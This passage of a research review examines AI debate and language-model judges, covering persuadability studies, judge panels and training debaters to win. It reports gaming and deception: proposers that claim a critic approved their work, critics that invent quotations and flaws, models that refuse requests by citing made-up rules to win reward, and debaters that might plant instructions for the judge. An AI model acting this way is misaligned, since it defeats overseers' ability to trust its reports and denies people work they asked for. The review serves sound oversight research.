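A legal study comes closer to debate, because its judges had to weigh arguments from two opposing sides. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, gave 20 model set-ups the facts of a court case and one argument for each party. The 15 cases came from appeal courts in the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland, and the human judges had disagreed in every case, so the right answer was disputed. Four models acted as advocates and wrote arguments of up to 300 words for either side. Because assignment was random, an advocate should win about half the time if the quality of its arguments made no difference.

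All 20 set-ups were persuadable. Averaged over pairs of advocates, the stronger one won 58% to 70% of the time, depending on the judge. In the most lopsided pairings, the stronger advocate won 63% to 91% of the time.

A judge that is hard to persuade isn't always reliable. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning was the least persuadable judge on average, but it changed its verdict in 58% of trials when Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the parties and their arguments. It also abandoned its original decision 82% of the time after reading a single argument against it. It probably couldn't tell which of two competing arguments was better. Gemini 3.1 Pro was much steadier, changing 11% of its verdicts when the order was reversed and 7% to 11% of its decisions after a single opposing argument.

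To separate content from presentation, Suttle and Lillis gave some advocates a summary of the arguments used in the real case. If strong advocates won mainly by finding better points, the summary should have narrowed the gap between strong and weak advocates. The gap narrowed with 14 of the 20 judges, but never by a statistically significant amount. In another test, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 each argued against a copy of themselves that hadn't seen the summary. The copy with the summary won more often in all eight combinations of advocate and judge, winning 51% to 68% of the time, but only one result was significant on its own.

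The choice of advocate also mattered more in US cases than in Irish ones in 34 of 40 comparisons. Since models probably know more US law, this again suggests that legal content plays a part. But most of the strong advocates' advantage remained when all advocates had the same arguments. This remaining advantage could come from clearer reasoning, better selection of arguments, or style, and only style would clearly be persuasion that adds no information.

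The number of arguments had no consistent effect across judges. The side that made more separate points won significantly more often with five judges and significantly less often with three. It won 59% of the time when one version of Qwen3-8B judged, but only 43% when one version of Gemini 3 Pro did. Sides that used several types of argument, such as precedent as well as the wording of a statute, won slightly more often with 15 judges, but the difference was significant for only three.

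These results are correlations, because nobody added arguments to a case while keeping everything else fixed. Counting arguments is also difficult. Two human annotators agreed on the number in only one of 50 submissions, and Suttle and Lillis used a model to count the rest.

Human readers may respond to different features than model judges do. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments, and both rated GPT-5.1 the most persuasive advocate, as the model judges did. But neither ranked GPT-4o last, though the model judges consistently did. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 pairs, so this is weak evidence about what lawyers find persuasive.

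### Repetition in debates between models

Untrained debaters return to earlier arguments. *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?* (2026) gives an example in which GPT-5.5 claims that the quality of art can be assessed objectively, and two turns later DeepSeek-V3.2 claims that it can be evaluated objectively. A different model repeated the claim, so a high rate of repeated arguments doesn't necessarily mean that debaters are repeating themselves.

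A literature search found no experiment that tests how a debate judge responds when one side's argument is repeated or paraphrased while the evidence stays fixed. Studies that vary the length or number of arguments are poor substitutes because the extra text or points may contain new reasons.

### Judges who check the critic and judges who report it

Elasky and colleagues tested debate with no evidence hidden from the judge. Their measure of the judge's performance, macro-F1, starts with a score for each class of answer, correct and incorrect:

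F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

In the F1 score for correct answers, TP is the number of correct answers the judge accepts, FP is the number of incorrect answers it accepts, and FN is the number of correct answers it rejects. The score for incorrect answers uses the same formula with the roles reversed, and macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. If 70% of answers are correct, a judge that accepts every answer has an accuracy of 70% but a macro-F1 of 41%.

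The table shows debate's gain over consultancy in macro-F1 points and the share of correct verdicts in which the judge checked the answer for itself.

| Task | Debater | Judge | Gain from debate | Checked in consultancy | Checked in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
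| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

With a simpler prompt, the gain for the first pairing fell to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues consider the more reliable figure. In the three pairings where debate helped, the critic classified answers better than the judge did alone, and the judge kept checking; neither was true of the other two pairings.

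Because the two conditions held or failed together, the experiment can't show whether each one matters separately. The three successful pairings also used the most capable models. Elasky and colleagues therefore call their explanation a hypothesis.

The comparison with consultancy also shows that advocacy can sway a judge that already has all the evidence. Hearing the proposer defend its answer made judges more likely to accept the answer, whether or not it was correct. In the successful pairings, adding a critic reduced the share of incorrect answers the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. On the coding tasks, adding a second consultant did not help as much, so the improvement doesn't seem to come from more text or computation.

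Rebuttals made no measurable difference in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues. In the successful pairings, judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. This is mildly reassuring about repetition, because debaters have the least left to say in the later rounds. But the researchers didn't control what the rebuttals contained, and they hadn't trained the debaters to win.

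### The same debates before people and models

Carro and colleagues compared human and machine judges in 2026. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. Human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. The table shows the results for five models. For the last two columns, they told half of the judges to hold a true general belief about the topic and the other half a false one. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

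| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Before, with assigned beliefs | After, with assigned beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4%* | 51.5% | 52.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 52.3% | 50.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 52.5% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 50.3% | 60.1%* |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 53.8% | 60.9%* |

Without assigned beliefs, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly (p = .044), while Claude Sonnet 4 fell by an amount just short of significance (p = .068). None of the three small open-source models improved significantly in any condition, and Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5% without assigned beliefs.

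Part of the contrast with people comes from how accurate the judges were before the debate. Models that already answered about 85% of the questions correctly couldn't gain 16 points. Debate reduced wrong answers by 28% for people and 37% for GPT-5.2, so GPT-5.2 did at least as well on this measure.

Assigning beliefs to the models gives them a starting point closer to people's, but it creates judges unlike any person. When told to hold the false belief, Claude Sonnet 4 got 13% of answers right before the debate, GPT-5.2 got 17% and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 4%. The models were probably following an instruction rather than reasoning from a belief they had formed. Debate raised Gemini's score to 20% but lowered GPT-5.2's to 6%.

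Low starting scores explain why some judges had more room to improve, but not why others got worse. A judge who weighs arguments correctly shouldn't lose accuracy on average. If the drops in accuracy for Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemma are real, these models gave the arguments too much weight relative to their prior knowledge. Each debate was at most about 600 words long, so context limits are unlikely to explain the drops. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy also fell from 84.4% to 76.6% after consultancy, which suggests that the problem was persuasive argument in general rather than debate.

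Carro and colleagues changed the judge and the format but did not add padding or repetition to the debates, so their results do not show that models are more susceptible than people to empty arguments.

### Panels of judges

Combining several opinions worked well for people. Under majority voting, the accuracy of human groups rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When more confident judges' votes counted for more, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy further.

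Neither form of voting significantly improved the accuracy of panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, all with assigned beliefs. Requiring the copies to reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Panels of seven judges were no more accurate than panels of three.

Using a mix of models helped more than adding judges. In seven-judge panels of different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, while in panels of one model, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, a change that was not significant. In three-judge panels of one model, 25.8% of judges who were right but outnumbered gave up the right answer, and 17.7% of those who were wrong and outnumbered adopted it. But in mixed panels, 18.7% gave up the right answer and 25.8% adopted it.

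These discussions can lead to double counting. If two copies of a model agree because they share a weakness, a third copy that treats their agreement as two independent opinions will give it too much weight. It is hard to tell how much this contributed, because Carro and colleagues decided in advance which judges would start with the false belief.

Different models can share mistakes too. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gave three language models 84 cases that one judging system had confidently gotten wrong. The models repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 predicted by the study's baseline. Some of these cases may be mislabeled, in which case the judges agreed on a reasonable answer. If the labels are correct, a majority vote would leave most of these errors in place.

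### Attention in people and machines

Some of the reasons empty arguments might sway people should not apply to machines. The table compares the main reasons and separates conclusions based on the experiments above from inferences about how language models work.

| Possible problem | What to expect from a machine judge | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Missing points through tiredness or skimming | Should mostly disappear in short debates | Inference |
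| Losing a point in a long transcript | Should remain | Inference |
| Thinking too little before deciding | Remains, but developers can set the budget | Experiments, with mixed results |
| Knowing the evidence but weighing it badly | Remains | Experiments |
| Forgetting that a debater lied before | Usually complete, unless someone supplies the record | Inference |
| Sharing mistakes with other judges or debaters | Probably worse than for people | Experiments on judges; inference for debaters |
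| Mistaking an argument for an instruction | Largely new | Inference, with indirect evidence |

A language model processes every word of a transcript each time it gives a verdict, and it processes the 500th debate of the day the same way as the first. A reminder helps a person who skimmed past a piece of evidence, but a model judging a short debate should not need one. A model that reasons before answering can also return to earlier passages as often as its token limit allows.

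But a judge may take in a fact and still give it too little weight. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) studies claims with evidence on both sides, where the judge can answer that the evidence is mixed. In one version, the judge lists the evidence for and against the claim before giving its verdict. In most cases where a judge wrongly took a side, it had already listed the evidence against that side. The two open-weight models had listed it less often, in 47% and 35% of such cases. A reminder won't help a judge that has already listed the point, but repetition could still change how much weight the judge gives it.

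One way this could happen is through the attention mechanism in most language models. To interpret each word, the model combines information from the words before it, using weights that add up to one. In simplified form, the weight on passage i is

w_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

where s_i is a score for how relevant the passage appears. If one debater makes a point once and the other makes an equally relevant-looking point three times, the repeated point gets three quarters of the weight. Padding also takes some of the weight, so crowding out could get worse as the transcript grows. Real models have many layers and could learn to discount duplicates, so the formula shows only that the effect is possible.

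### Reasoning budgets

For a machine judge, thinking takes computation rather than mental effort, and developers decide how much computation to pay for, much as the cost λ determines how much a rationally inattentive person learns. Feng and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120B became more consistent as they increased its reasoning effort. Writing one marking scheme per question and using it for every comparison also reduced inconsistent verdicts by 16%. The models had apparently been changing their standards from one pair of answers to the next.

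The results of the legal experiment were less encouraging. More reasoning made large proprietary models less persuadable in five of six comparisons, but the differences were not statistically significant, and the pattern often reversed in smaller models. Moving GPT-5-nano from minimal to medium reasoning cut the share of verdicts that changed with the order of the arguments from 58% to 31%. More reasoning made little difference to this error in larger models that were already reasoning. For GPT-5.1, the share was 14% with low reasoning effort and 17% with medium.

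### Memory

A person who judges many debates may notice when a debater repeats a misleading argument. A model judge usually starts each debate with no memory of earlier ones, so the same argument can mislead it every time. Developers could give the judge a record of past debates or train it on its mistakes, but the debater's reputation would then influence the judge's decisions along with its arguments.

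A judge can also be easier to sway when it sees its own earlier decision. Suttle and Lillis first asked models to decide a case, then showed them an argument for the other side. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 saw only the new argument, it chose the other side in 11% to 18% of cases, depending on its reasoning budget. When it also saw its earlier decision and the argument came as a reply from the user, it switched in 55% to 66% of cases. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. GPT-5.1, however, switched less often when it could see its earlier decision.

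Debate should weaken this kind of sycophancy, because the judge hears from two sides and neither speaks for the user. The sycophancy might return if judges can record a provisional verdict and then receive replies.

### Shared training and embedded instructions

Debaters and model judges are often trained on similar text and sometimes belong to the same model family. If training has taught both to associate headings and technical language with good answers, a debater may write in the style its judge overrates even without being trained to win debates. Human judges don't share that training, although they have similar weaknesses.

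Model judges also receive the rules of the debate and the debaters' speeches as text in the same input. A debater might write that the rules require a verdict for its side, or that an earlier judge has decided the case. Neither claim is evidence about who took the watch. A person would usually recognise such a claim as part of the speech, but a model might treat it as an instruction.

In Carro and colleagues' experiments with assigned beliefs, telling Gemini 2.5 Pro to hold a false belief reduced its accuracy from 92% to 4% before it had read any arguments. This shows how much damage an instruction can do when a judge follows it. But the instruction was in the system prompt, which models learn to obey, and the same words in a debater's speech should have much less authority. The result therefore doesn't show how often a debater could get a judge to follow such an instruction.

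### Rerunning the judge

Researchers can run a model judge again on an edited transcript without it remembering the original. This makes it possible to measure the effect of a single passage m as

P(A wins | full transcript) − P(A wins | transcript without m)

A person's first reading would influence the second, so an experiment needs different people for each version. The same model can judge both versions in separate runs, and the main expense is computation. If mentioning the boot print a second time raises a debater's chance of winning from 60% to 70%, about 350 votes on each version would give an 80% chance of detecting the change.

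Deleting a passage also shortens the speech, and the opponent's reply may refer to the missing text. A better test would start from a transcript that mentions the boot print once, then add a paraphrase of that evidence to one copy and an irrelevant paragraph of the same length to another. If only the paraphrase helps the debater, the judge is probably counting the same evidence twice. If both additions help equally, the judge is responding to length or losing track of the opponent's arguments.

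Someone has to confirm that the text added in these tests contains no new reason, and the results apply only to the model tested. Being able to rerun an identical judge also helps the debaters, because during training they can try thousands of variations on an argument and have the winning ones reinforced.

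## What debaters learn when they are trained to win

Most of the biases that researchers have measured on fixed transcripts look small. Training can magnify them, because each update makes winning arguments more common. Suppose a debater can add a flourish to a speech or leave it out. In a simple model of training, each update multiplies the odds of adding it by the same factor, so after t updates

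odds of adding it = initial odds × e^(ηΔt)

where Δ is how much the flourish raises the debater's chance of winning and η is the size of each update. With η = 1 and Δ = 0.05, a flourish that starts out in 1% of speeches appears in 99% of them after about 184 updates. Halving its effect only doubles the wait. Five percentage points is less than the 8.6-point effect in the detective-story debates.

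Debaters can also reuse empty persuasion, such as a confident tone, with any proof, whereas a counterexample refutes only one. Kenton and colleagues found signs of this in their 2026 training experiment. When they cut the training set to a fifth of its size, a model rewarded for true answers did much worse on new problems than on the ones it had practised. For a model rewarded by a judge, this gap grew only slightly. They infer that learning to convince a judge carries over to new problems more easily than learning mathematics, perhaps because the judge makes the same mistakes on every problem.

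Telling the judge to ignore persuasive language doesn't seem to protect it. The judge in this experiment had that instruction, but a model trained without an opponent still learned to fool it.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, report that a model first finds the weakness in the judge with the highest product of two rates: how often the model already produces the relevant kind of text, and how often the judge wrongly accepts it. Untrained debaters already return to old points, so a model should easily discover repetition if the judge rewards it.

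### Early experiments with hidden texts

Two papers from 2024 gave reason for optimism because they found that judges became more accurate as debaters got better at winning. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and co-authors generated several versions of an argument and kept the one that did best with the judge, without retraining the debaters. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained their debaters with direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse outputs.

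Both projects used QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts. The debaters could read the text, but the judge could not. A judge who can't read the text learns something from almost every accurate quotation. A debater that wins more often may have become better at finding the right passage, so its arguments can become both more persuasive and more informative. When the judge already has all the material, better presentation may account for more of any increase in a debater's win rate.

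The researchers also assigned each debater an answer to defend. The experiments could therefore show whether judges chose correctly between two fixed answers, but not whether training for debate makes a model's own answers more accurate.

### Training a proposer and a critic on mathematics

Kenton and colleagues removed both features. Their judge sees the whole problem, and the proposer chooses its own answer. Each round of training has four steps:

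1. The proposer reads a problem like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition, and writes a solution.
2. The critic, which is the same model with different instructions, reads the solution and responds.
3. The judge reads both and casts its eight votes. The proposer's reward is the share r in its favour, and the critic's is 1 − r.
4. Training adjusts the model that plays both roles, but not the judge.

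The debaters ran on a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash and could reason privately before they wrote. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve 66.7% of the held-out problems on its own. The debating model started slightly below that level and soon passed it. In the debate runs, Kenton and colleagues used the right answers only to measure progress.

Accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 72.6% with one-sided RLAIF, in which the judge reads the solution without any criticism, 74.7% with debate, and 77.3% in a run that rewarded the model for matching the true answer. Debate thus closed about 45% of the gap between one-sided RLAIF and true-answer rewards.

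The two-point difference is less certain than it looks. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but they warn that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. The 77.3% also comes from a single training run, so the 45% is only a rough estimate.

After accuracy peaked under one-sided RLAIF, it fell while the judge's rewards kept rising. With debate, accuracy stayed near its highest level. This difference matters more than the peak itself because developers can't see when accuracy has peaked on a task without known answers. They need a method that stays accurate even if they train too long.

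Part of the benefit might come from slower training. To keep debate stable, Kenton and colleagues reduced the learning rate to a quarter of the rate used in one-sided training, and only about half of each batch trained the proposer. After the same number of steps, the debating proposer had so far had less opportunity to learn how to fool the judge. Slower training alone wouldn't obviously produce a higher peak, but a one-sided run at the lower rate would show how much of the delay in judge hacking comes from slower training.

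### Measuring the judge during training

Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which compares its verdicts with the true answers:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP, FP and FN are the same counts as in the F1 score for correct answers, and TN is the number of incorrect solutions the judge rejects. An MCC of 1 means every verdict is right, and 0 means the verdicts are unrelated to the truth.

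The made-up figures below show why the proposer's win rate is a poor guide to the judge's quality. In each row, the judge sees 70 correct and 30 incorrect solutions.

| Situation | Correct solutions accepted | Incorrect solutions accepted | Proposer's win rate | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63 | 6 | 69% | 0.69 |
| Proposer has learned to fool the judge | 68 | 24 | 92% | 0.29 |
| Critic has learned to fool the judge | 14 | 1 | 15% | 0.21 |

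MCC falls no matter which side exploits the judge. In the real experiment, it declined steadily under one-sided RLAIF but stayed stable for much longer with debate.

### What the proposer learned without an opponent

In the one-sided runs, the proposer learned to write in an authoritative tone, skip difficult steps and declare problems flawed. It also inserted comments written as if the judge or an opponent had already approved its work. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained these comments, and by 60% nearly all did. Over the same period, the judge became less careful. Its written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and it often followed the proposer's steps without questioning them.

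In one late example, a secretary always types the top letter on a pile. Nine letters arrive in order during the day, and letter 8 is typed before lunch. The task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch. The proposer assumed that letter 9 would be typed next and got 128. The right answer is 704, because letter 9 may also have been typed before lunch, or may be typed at any point among the remaining letters.

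The solution gives the figure 128 about ten times. It also includes a prediction of an "Easy win" and a claim that the critic can find no flaw, although no critic took part. The judge accepted the answer, but we can't tell from the transcript whether the repetition helped, because the judge also made the proposer's mistaken assumption in its own evaluation. The transcript does show that training against a judge can produce, and fail to discourage, a lot of text that adds nothing.

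Kenton and colleagues also tried two changes that didn't involve a critic. Asking the judge to pick the better of two solutions led to faster judge hacking. Requiring numbered steps of limited length lowered peak accuracy, and accuracy then fell faster than in the ordinary one-sided runs.

### What the critic learned

Debate removed the proposer's most obvious tricks, but the critic developed its own. At first the critic often conceded that a solution was correct, as instructed, but by late in training it rarely did. Its reward of 1 − r reinforced only rejections, and it learned the same behaviour whether it was instructed to be honest or to make the strongest case against the proposer.

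Some of the critic's objections were useful. In one debate, the proposer had to find the smallest possible value of an expression in three positive numbers. The critic pointed out that the numbers had to be solutions of a certain equation, and that at the proposer's supposed minimum this equation had only one real solution. The objection took fewer than 100 words and gave the judge a specific claim to check.

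At other times, the critic objected to trivial ambiguities, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. These objections seldom won a majority of the eight votes, but they sometimes won a few, which training also rewards. In a post about the experiment, Kenton and colleagues add that the critic used bold type and capitals, and demanded that the judge reject the solution, claiming it had a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw.

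The critic may resort to such methods partly because honest persuasion is hard to learn. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues trained only the critic and based its reward on the true answers. The critic learned to classify solutions fairly well when it was rewarded for its own verdicts, but improved only slowly when it had to convince the judge of the truth. It could evidently tell correct solutions from incorrect ones in many cases, but had trouble using that knowledge to win the judge's votes. The judge may have changed its initial verdict too rarely, or its votes may have been too erratic for the critic to learn from.

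### The effect of word limits

In preliminary runs without a limit on the length of criticism, the critic's speeches grew much longer, and the critic soon won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues report that the proposer's accuracy collapsed. They think debate training with current models leads to judge hacking by default, unless developers restrict the players in some way.

They then tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words. The limits applied to criticism and rebuttals, but not to the proposer's original solution or to anyone's private reasoning. The instructions stated the limit, and debaters lost reward in proportion to how far they exceeded it. Training was stable and peak accuracy was similar at all three limits. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive and emphatic and occasionally dominated the debate, but the proposer's accuracy held up.

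Kenton and colleagues attribute the runaway critic to the judge's verbosity bias, which also appears in tests on fixed text. That is plausible, but a longer speech also has room for more objections, including false ones, and it may crowd out the proposer's solution. The unrestricted runs don't separate these explanations. Comparing critiques that make the same objections at different lengths would show whether the judge was rewarding length itself.

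A 100-word limit may also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle mistake clearly, and the proposer can then keep making that kind of mistake. The similar results at 50 and 150 words suggest that this problem was small for competition mathematics, where pointing out one wrong step can be enough to refute a solution. They are weaker evidence about tasks that need a longer explanation.

### Weaker judges and rebuttals

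Kenton and colleagues next weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The judge could then rarely solve problems itself, so it had to rely more on the debaters.

Without a critic, the proposer quickly learned to exploit the weakened judge. Adding a critic slowed the decline in accuracy, and letting the proposer answer the critic in a rebuttal slowed it further. With a rebuttal, the proposer trained with the weakened judge was almost as accurate as the one trained with the normal judge and no rebuttal. In preliminary runs with the normal judge, adding a rebuttal gave no advantage, since performance was already stable.

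The speeches did not become more honest. Against the weakened judge, the critic mostly bluffed, inventing quotations from the solution and falsely claiming that the proposer had misread the problem. In the version with a rebuttal, the proposer responded with bold type, capitals and accusations, but the judge still focused more on the mathematics than it did without the rebuttal.

There are at least two possible reasons for the improvement. The proposer could expose an invented quotation by pointing to what it had actually written, which would give the judge a reason to distrust the criticism. Or emphasis from one side might have cancelled emphasis from the other, as equal repetition leaves the verdict unchanged in simple models of double counting. If cancellation explains the improvement, a rebuttal that only added emphasis would help as much as one that corrected a false quotation. Kenton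 and colleagues did not test this.

They did test debaters that start with bad instructions. Telling the proposer to give wrong answers lowered its initial accuracy, but training brought its peak close to the usual level. With the weakened judge, they also told both players to mislead. The critic invented errors throughout training and the judge performed worse, but the proposer reached roughly the same peak accuracy. It was apparently easier for the proposer to win with correct solutions than with deceptive ones. The debaters were only prompted to deceive, so the result may not hold for a model that has learned to do so.

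### When accuracy rises but the judge gets worse

Kenton and colleagues contrast their findings with those of Wells and co-authors (2026), where the proposer also became more accurate but the critic increasingly exploited the judge. The critic learned to condemn solutions harshly whether or not they contained a mistake, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. In the four-turn version, where the critic spoke last, it learned to agree with a solution at first and then attack it in its final speech.

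The two results fit together better than they seem to at first. The proposer learns from the difference between the rewards for correct and incorrect solutions. Write

g = P(accept | correct) − P(accept | incorrect)

Suppose the judge accepts 90% of correct solutions and 40% of incorrect ones, so g is 50 percentage points. If the critic's bluster lowers these rates to 60% and 10%, the judge rejects 40% of correct solutions, but g is still 50 points and the proposer has as much reason to be right as before. If the bluster lowers them to 20% and 5%, g shrinks to 15 points, and the advantage of being right becomes much harder to distinguish from random variation in the votes. If the critic wins every debate, the judge accepts no solutions and g is zero.

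Empty persuasion by the critic can therefore be harmless to the proposer's training, up to a point. Kenton and colleagues argue similarly that, because they use only the proposer's first answer after training, they mostly don't mind if the critic exaggerates or lies, provided the proposer becomes more accurate. But this defence doesn't apply when someone uses the finished debate to check an answer, because then the verdict has to be right.

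Several differences might explain why judge hacking got worse in one project and not in the other.

| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and co-authors |
|---|---|---|
| Debating model | Gemini 2.5 Flash-class | Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct |
| Problems | Hard competition mathematics | An easier set, known as MATH |
| Starting point | Room to improve at solving and criticising | Near the ceiling at both |
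| Length | Criticism limited to 50, 100 or 150 words | Private reasoning limited to 768 tokens |
| Main change during training | Judge stays reliable for longer | Critic exploits the judge |

Kenton and colleagues emphasise the starting point. They think the other model's developers had to handicap it by restricting its reasoning because it had little left to learn on MATH. An easy problem set would also encourage empty criticism. If 95% of solutions are correct, a critic can win at most 5% of debates without misleading the judge. At an accuracy of 70%, real mistakes are six times as common, so looking for them wins more debates. By the same reasoning, debates that are good early in training could get worse as the proposer improves.

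The critics' word limits may matter at least as much. The critic spoke last in the basic version of both experiments, so speaking order alone can't explain the contrast. Because the models, problems and word limits all differed between the experiments, nobody can yet say which difference was decisive.

### Selecting arguments instead of training debaters

Training runs are expensive, so the research group Arcadia Alignment imitated them by selection. In best-of-n selection, a model produces several answers and keeps the one that the judge scores highest. If a pool contains N answers and we draw n of them with replacement, the chance of ending up with the one ranked k (where N is the best) is

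(k/N)^n − ((k − 1)/N)^n

With ten draws from a pool of 50, the judge's favourite is chosen 18% of the time, compared with 2% for a single draw. Raising the number of draws, n, selects more strongly for what the judge prefers without changing the model.

Arcadia Alignment generated 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. The 28 main questions covered programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs in the Lean language. Without a critic, selecting harder for the judge's approval made programming solutions less accurate but puzzle answers about 20 points more accurate. Adding a critic countered judge hacking, in which wrong solutions win the judge's approval, on the programming and Lean tasks. Adding a rebuttal as well improved accuracy on programming and puzzles but reduced it on Lean.

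Selecting the most effective critiques, by contrast, made almost no difference on average compared with using a critic that simply followed its instructions. This appears to conflict with preliminary results from Kenton and colleagues, who found that debate with a fixed critic was no better than one-sided training. The results may differ because a proposer can learn what a fixed critic overlooks during a long training run, but not when its answer is only selected from ten. If a fixed critic turns out to be good enough, developers could avoid teaching the critic empty persuasion.

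The average also hides differences between questions. On five of the ten programming questions, selection helped because better critiques contained a numerical counterexample. On another question, where no critique contained one, selection reduced accuracy.

One of the successful critiques shows how hard it is to tell whether a critique gives the judge information or only appears to. The question was how many steps a random walk needs, on average, to visit every point of a branching network. The proposed program used a wrong formula. After a critique that found no failing case, the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right. A different critique used the example of three points in a line, with the walk starting in the middle. The critic claimed that the formula gives 6 and the true answer is 4, and the judge's estimate dropped to zero. The true answer is 5: one step to reach either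 end, then four more on average to reach the other. The critic had found a real failure but got the arithmetic wrong, and the judge seems to have accepted the counterexample without checking it.

For empty persuasion, the biggest limitation is that selection treats each question separately, while training can discover a trick that works on every question. Arcadia Alignment notes that its method can't detect such a trick, so its largely reassuring results don't rule out the kind of critic that emerged in the unrestricted training runs.

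### Convincing errors that contain no padding

An answer can become more persuasive without becoming longer or more emphatic. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained models on school mathematics using their own verdicts as the reward. Each model wrote several answers to a problem, judged each one without seeing the solution, and learned to prefer the answers it had accepted. The training involved no opponent, and the answer format kept accuracy low by discouraging step-by-step reasoning.

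The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed near 20%. A control run that rewarded correct answers didn't produce this inflation. In the main test, the share of wrong answers the judge accepted rose from 65% to 91%, and the gap between its acceptance rates for right and wrong answers shrank from 31 points to 6.

The size of the problem depends on how often the model is wrong. Rearranging the definitions gives

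acceptance rate − accuracy = (share wrong × share of wrong answers accepted) − (share right × share of right answers rejected)

so the difference can't exceed the share of wrong answers. It reached 73.5 points when the ceiling was about 80. When the model could reason step by step and was right far more often, the difference was only 9 to 13 points.

With training, the wrong answers that fooled the judge became shorter on average. They looked orderly but contained bad arithmetic, so any defence that only checks for verbosity or emphasis would miss them. They also fooled judges that had played no part in the training. Requiring three judges from different model families to agree still let through 55% of the wrong answers, up from 44% before training.

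Zhou found that the judge accepted 1% of wrong answers when it had to commit to its own answer before assessing the one it was given, compared with 72% when it was merely told to recompute. However, this depends on a judge that can solve the problem, and debate is meant for cases where the judge often can't.

### What makes a judge easier to exploit

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tested whether hacking depends on how far the debaters outclass the judge. The study paired two small models, of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, with judges of different sizes on school mathematics. There was no opposing debater. Wang described the judges by their AUC, the probability that a judge scores a random correct answer higher than a random incorrect one.

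Judges with a higher AUC at the start were less fooled by the end (rank correlation −0.69 across 12 pairings, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). A bigger lead over the model being trained did not clearly delay the hacking. In one planned comparison, the judge with the larger lead was hacked about three and a half times sooner. Across model families, size was a poor predictor of how badly a judge was fooled. Three judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters ended at 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85 on a scale where 1 means the judge accepts every wrong answer.

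Wang had too few pairings to formally separate the effect of the judge's quality from that of its lead over the model it supervised. Only one judge was smaller than the model it supervised, and it could solve about as many problems, so the study barely tests the situation debate is meant for, in which a weaker judge supervises a stronger model. An AI model also ran the analysis and wrote the manuscript under Wang's direction. The results are best treated as a reason to directly test how well a judge can tell right answers from wrong ones, instead of inferring this from its size.

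Even that test may not predict what happens in training. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to imitate a stronger one, then used them to reward other models on general writing tasks. Some judges gave a score immediately, and others reasoned first. Both kinds agreed with the stronger judge to a fairly similar extent on fixed examples. But in training, models quickly learned to exploit the judges that didn't reason, and the stronger judge's scores for their work began to fall.

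Models trained with reasoning judges still earned high scores from the stronger judge, but partly by deceiving it too. They learned to decline a request, invent a rule that the request supposedly broke, and praise their own refusal. One 8-billion-parameter model that used this strategy won about 90% of comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash in a creative-writing benchmark that usually uses GPT-4.1 as the judge. Training with a judge that reasons more carefully can therefore lead a model to more sophisticated deception. These models faced no opponent, which might have pointed out that the rule didn't exist.

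### Empty persuasion and fabricated claims

These experiments mix two failures with different causes. The judge can be persuaded by an empty argument, which offers no new reason to believe anything, or by a fabricated claim, which offers a false reason. A judge that ignored tone and never counted a point twice could still believe an invented quotation.

An ideal reader would learn nothing from any solution in mathematics, so a more practical test is to remove the emphasis and repetition from a speech and check whether it still makes the same claims about the solution. If it does, the removed text was empty.

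| Learned behaviour | Who learned it | Kind of argument |
|---|---|---|
| Restating the answer and predicting victory | Proposer without a critic | Empty |
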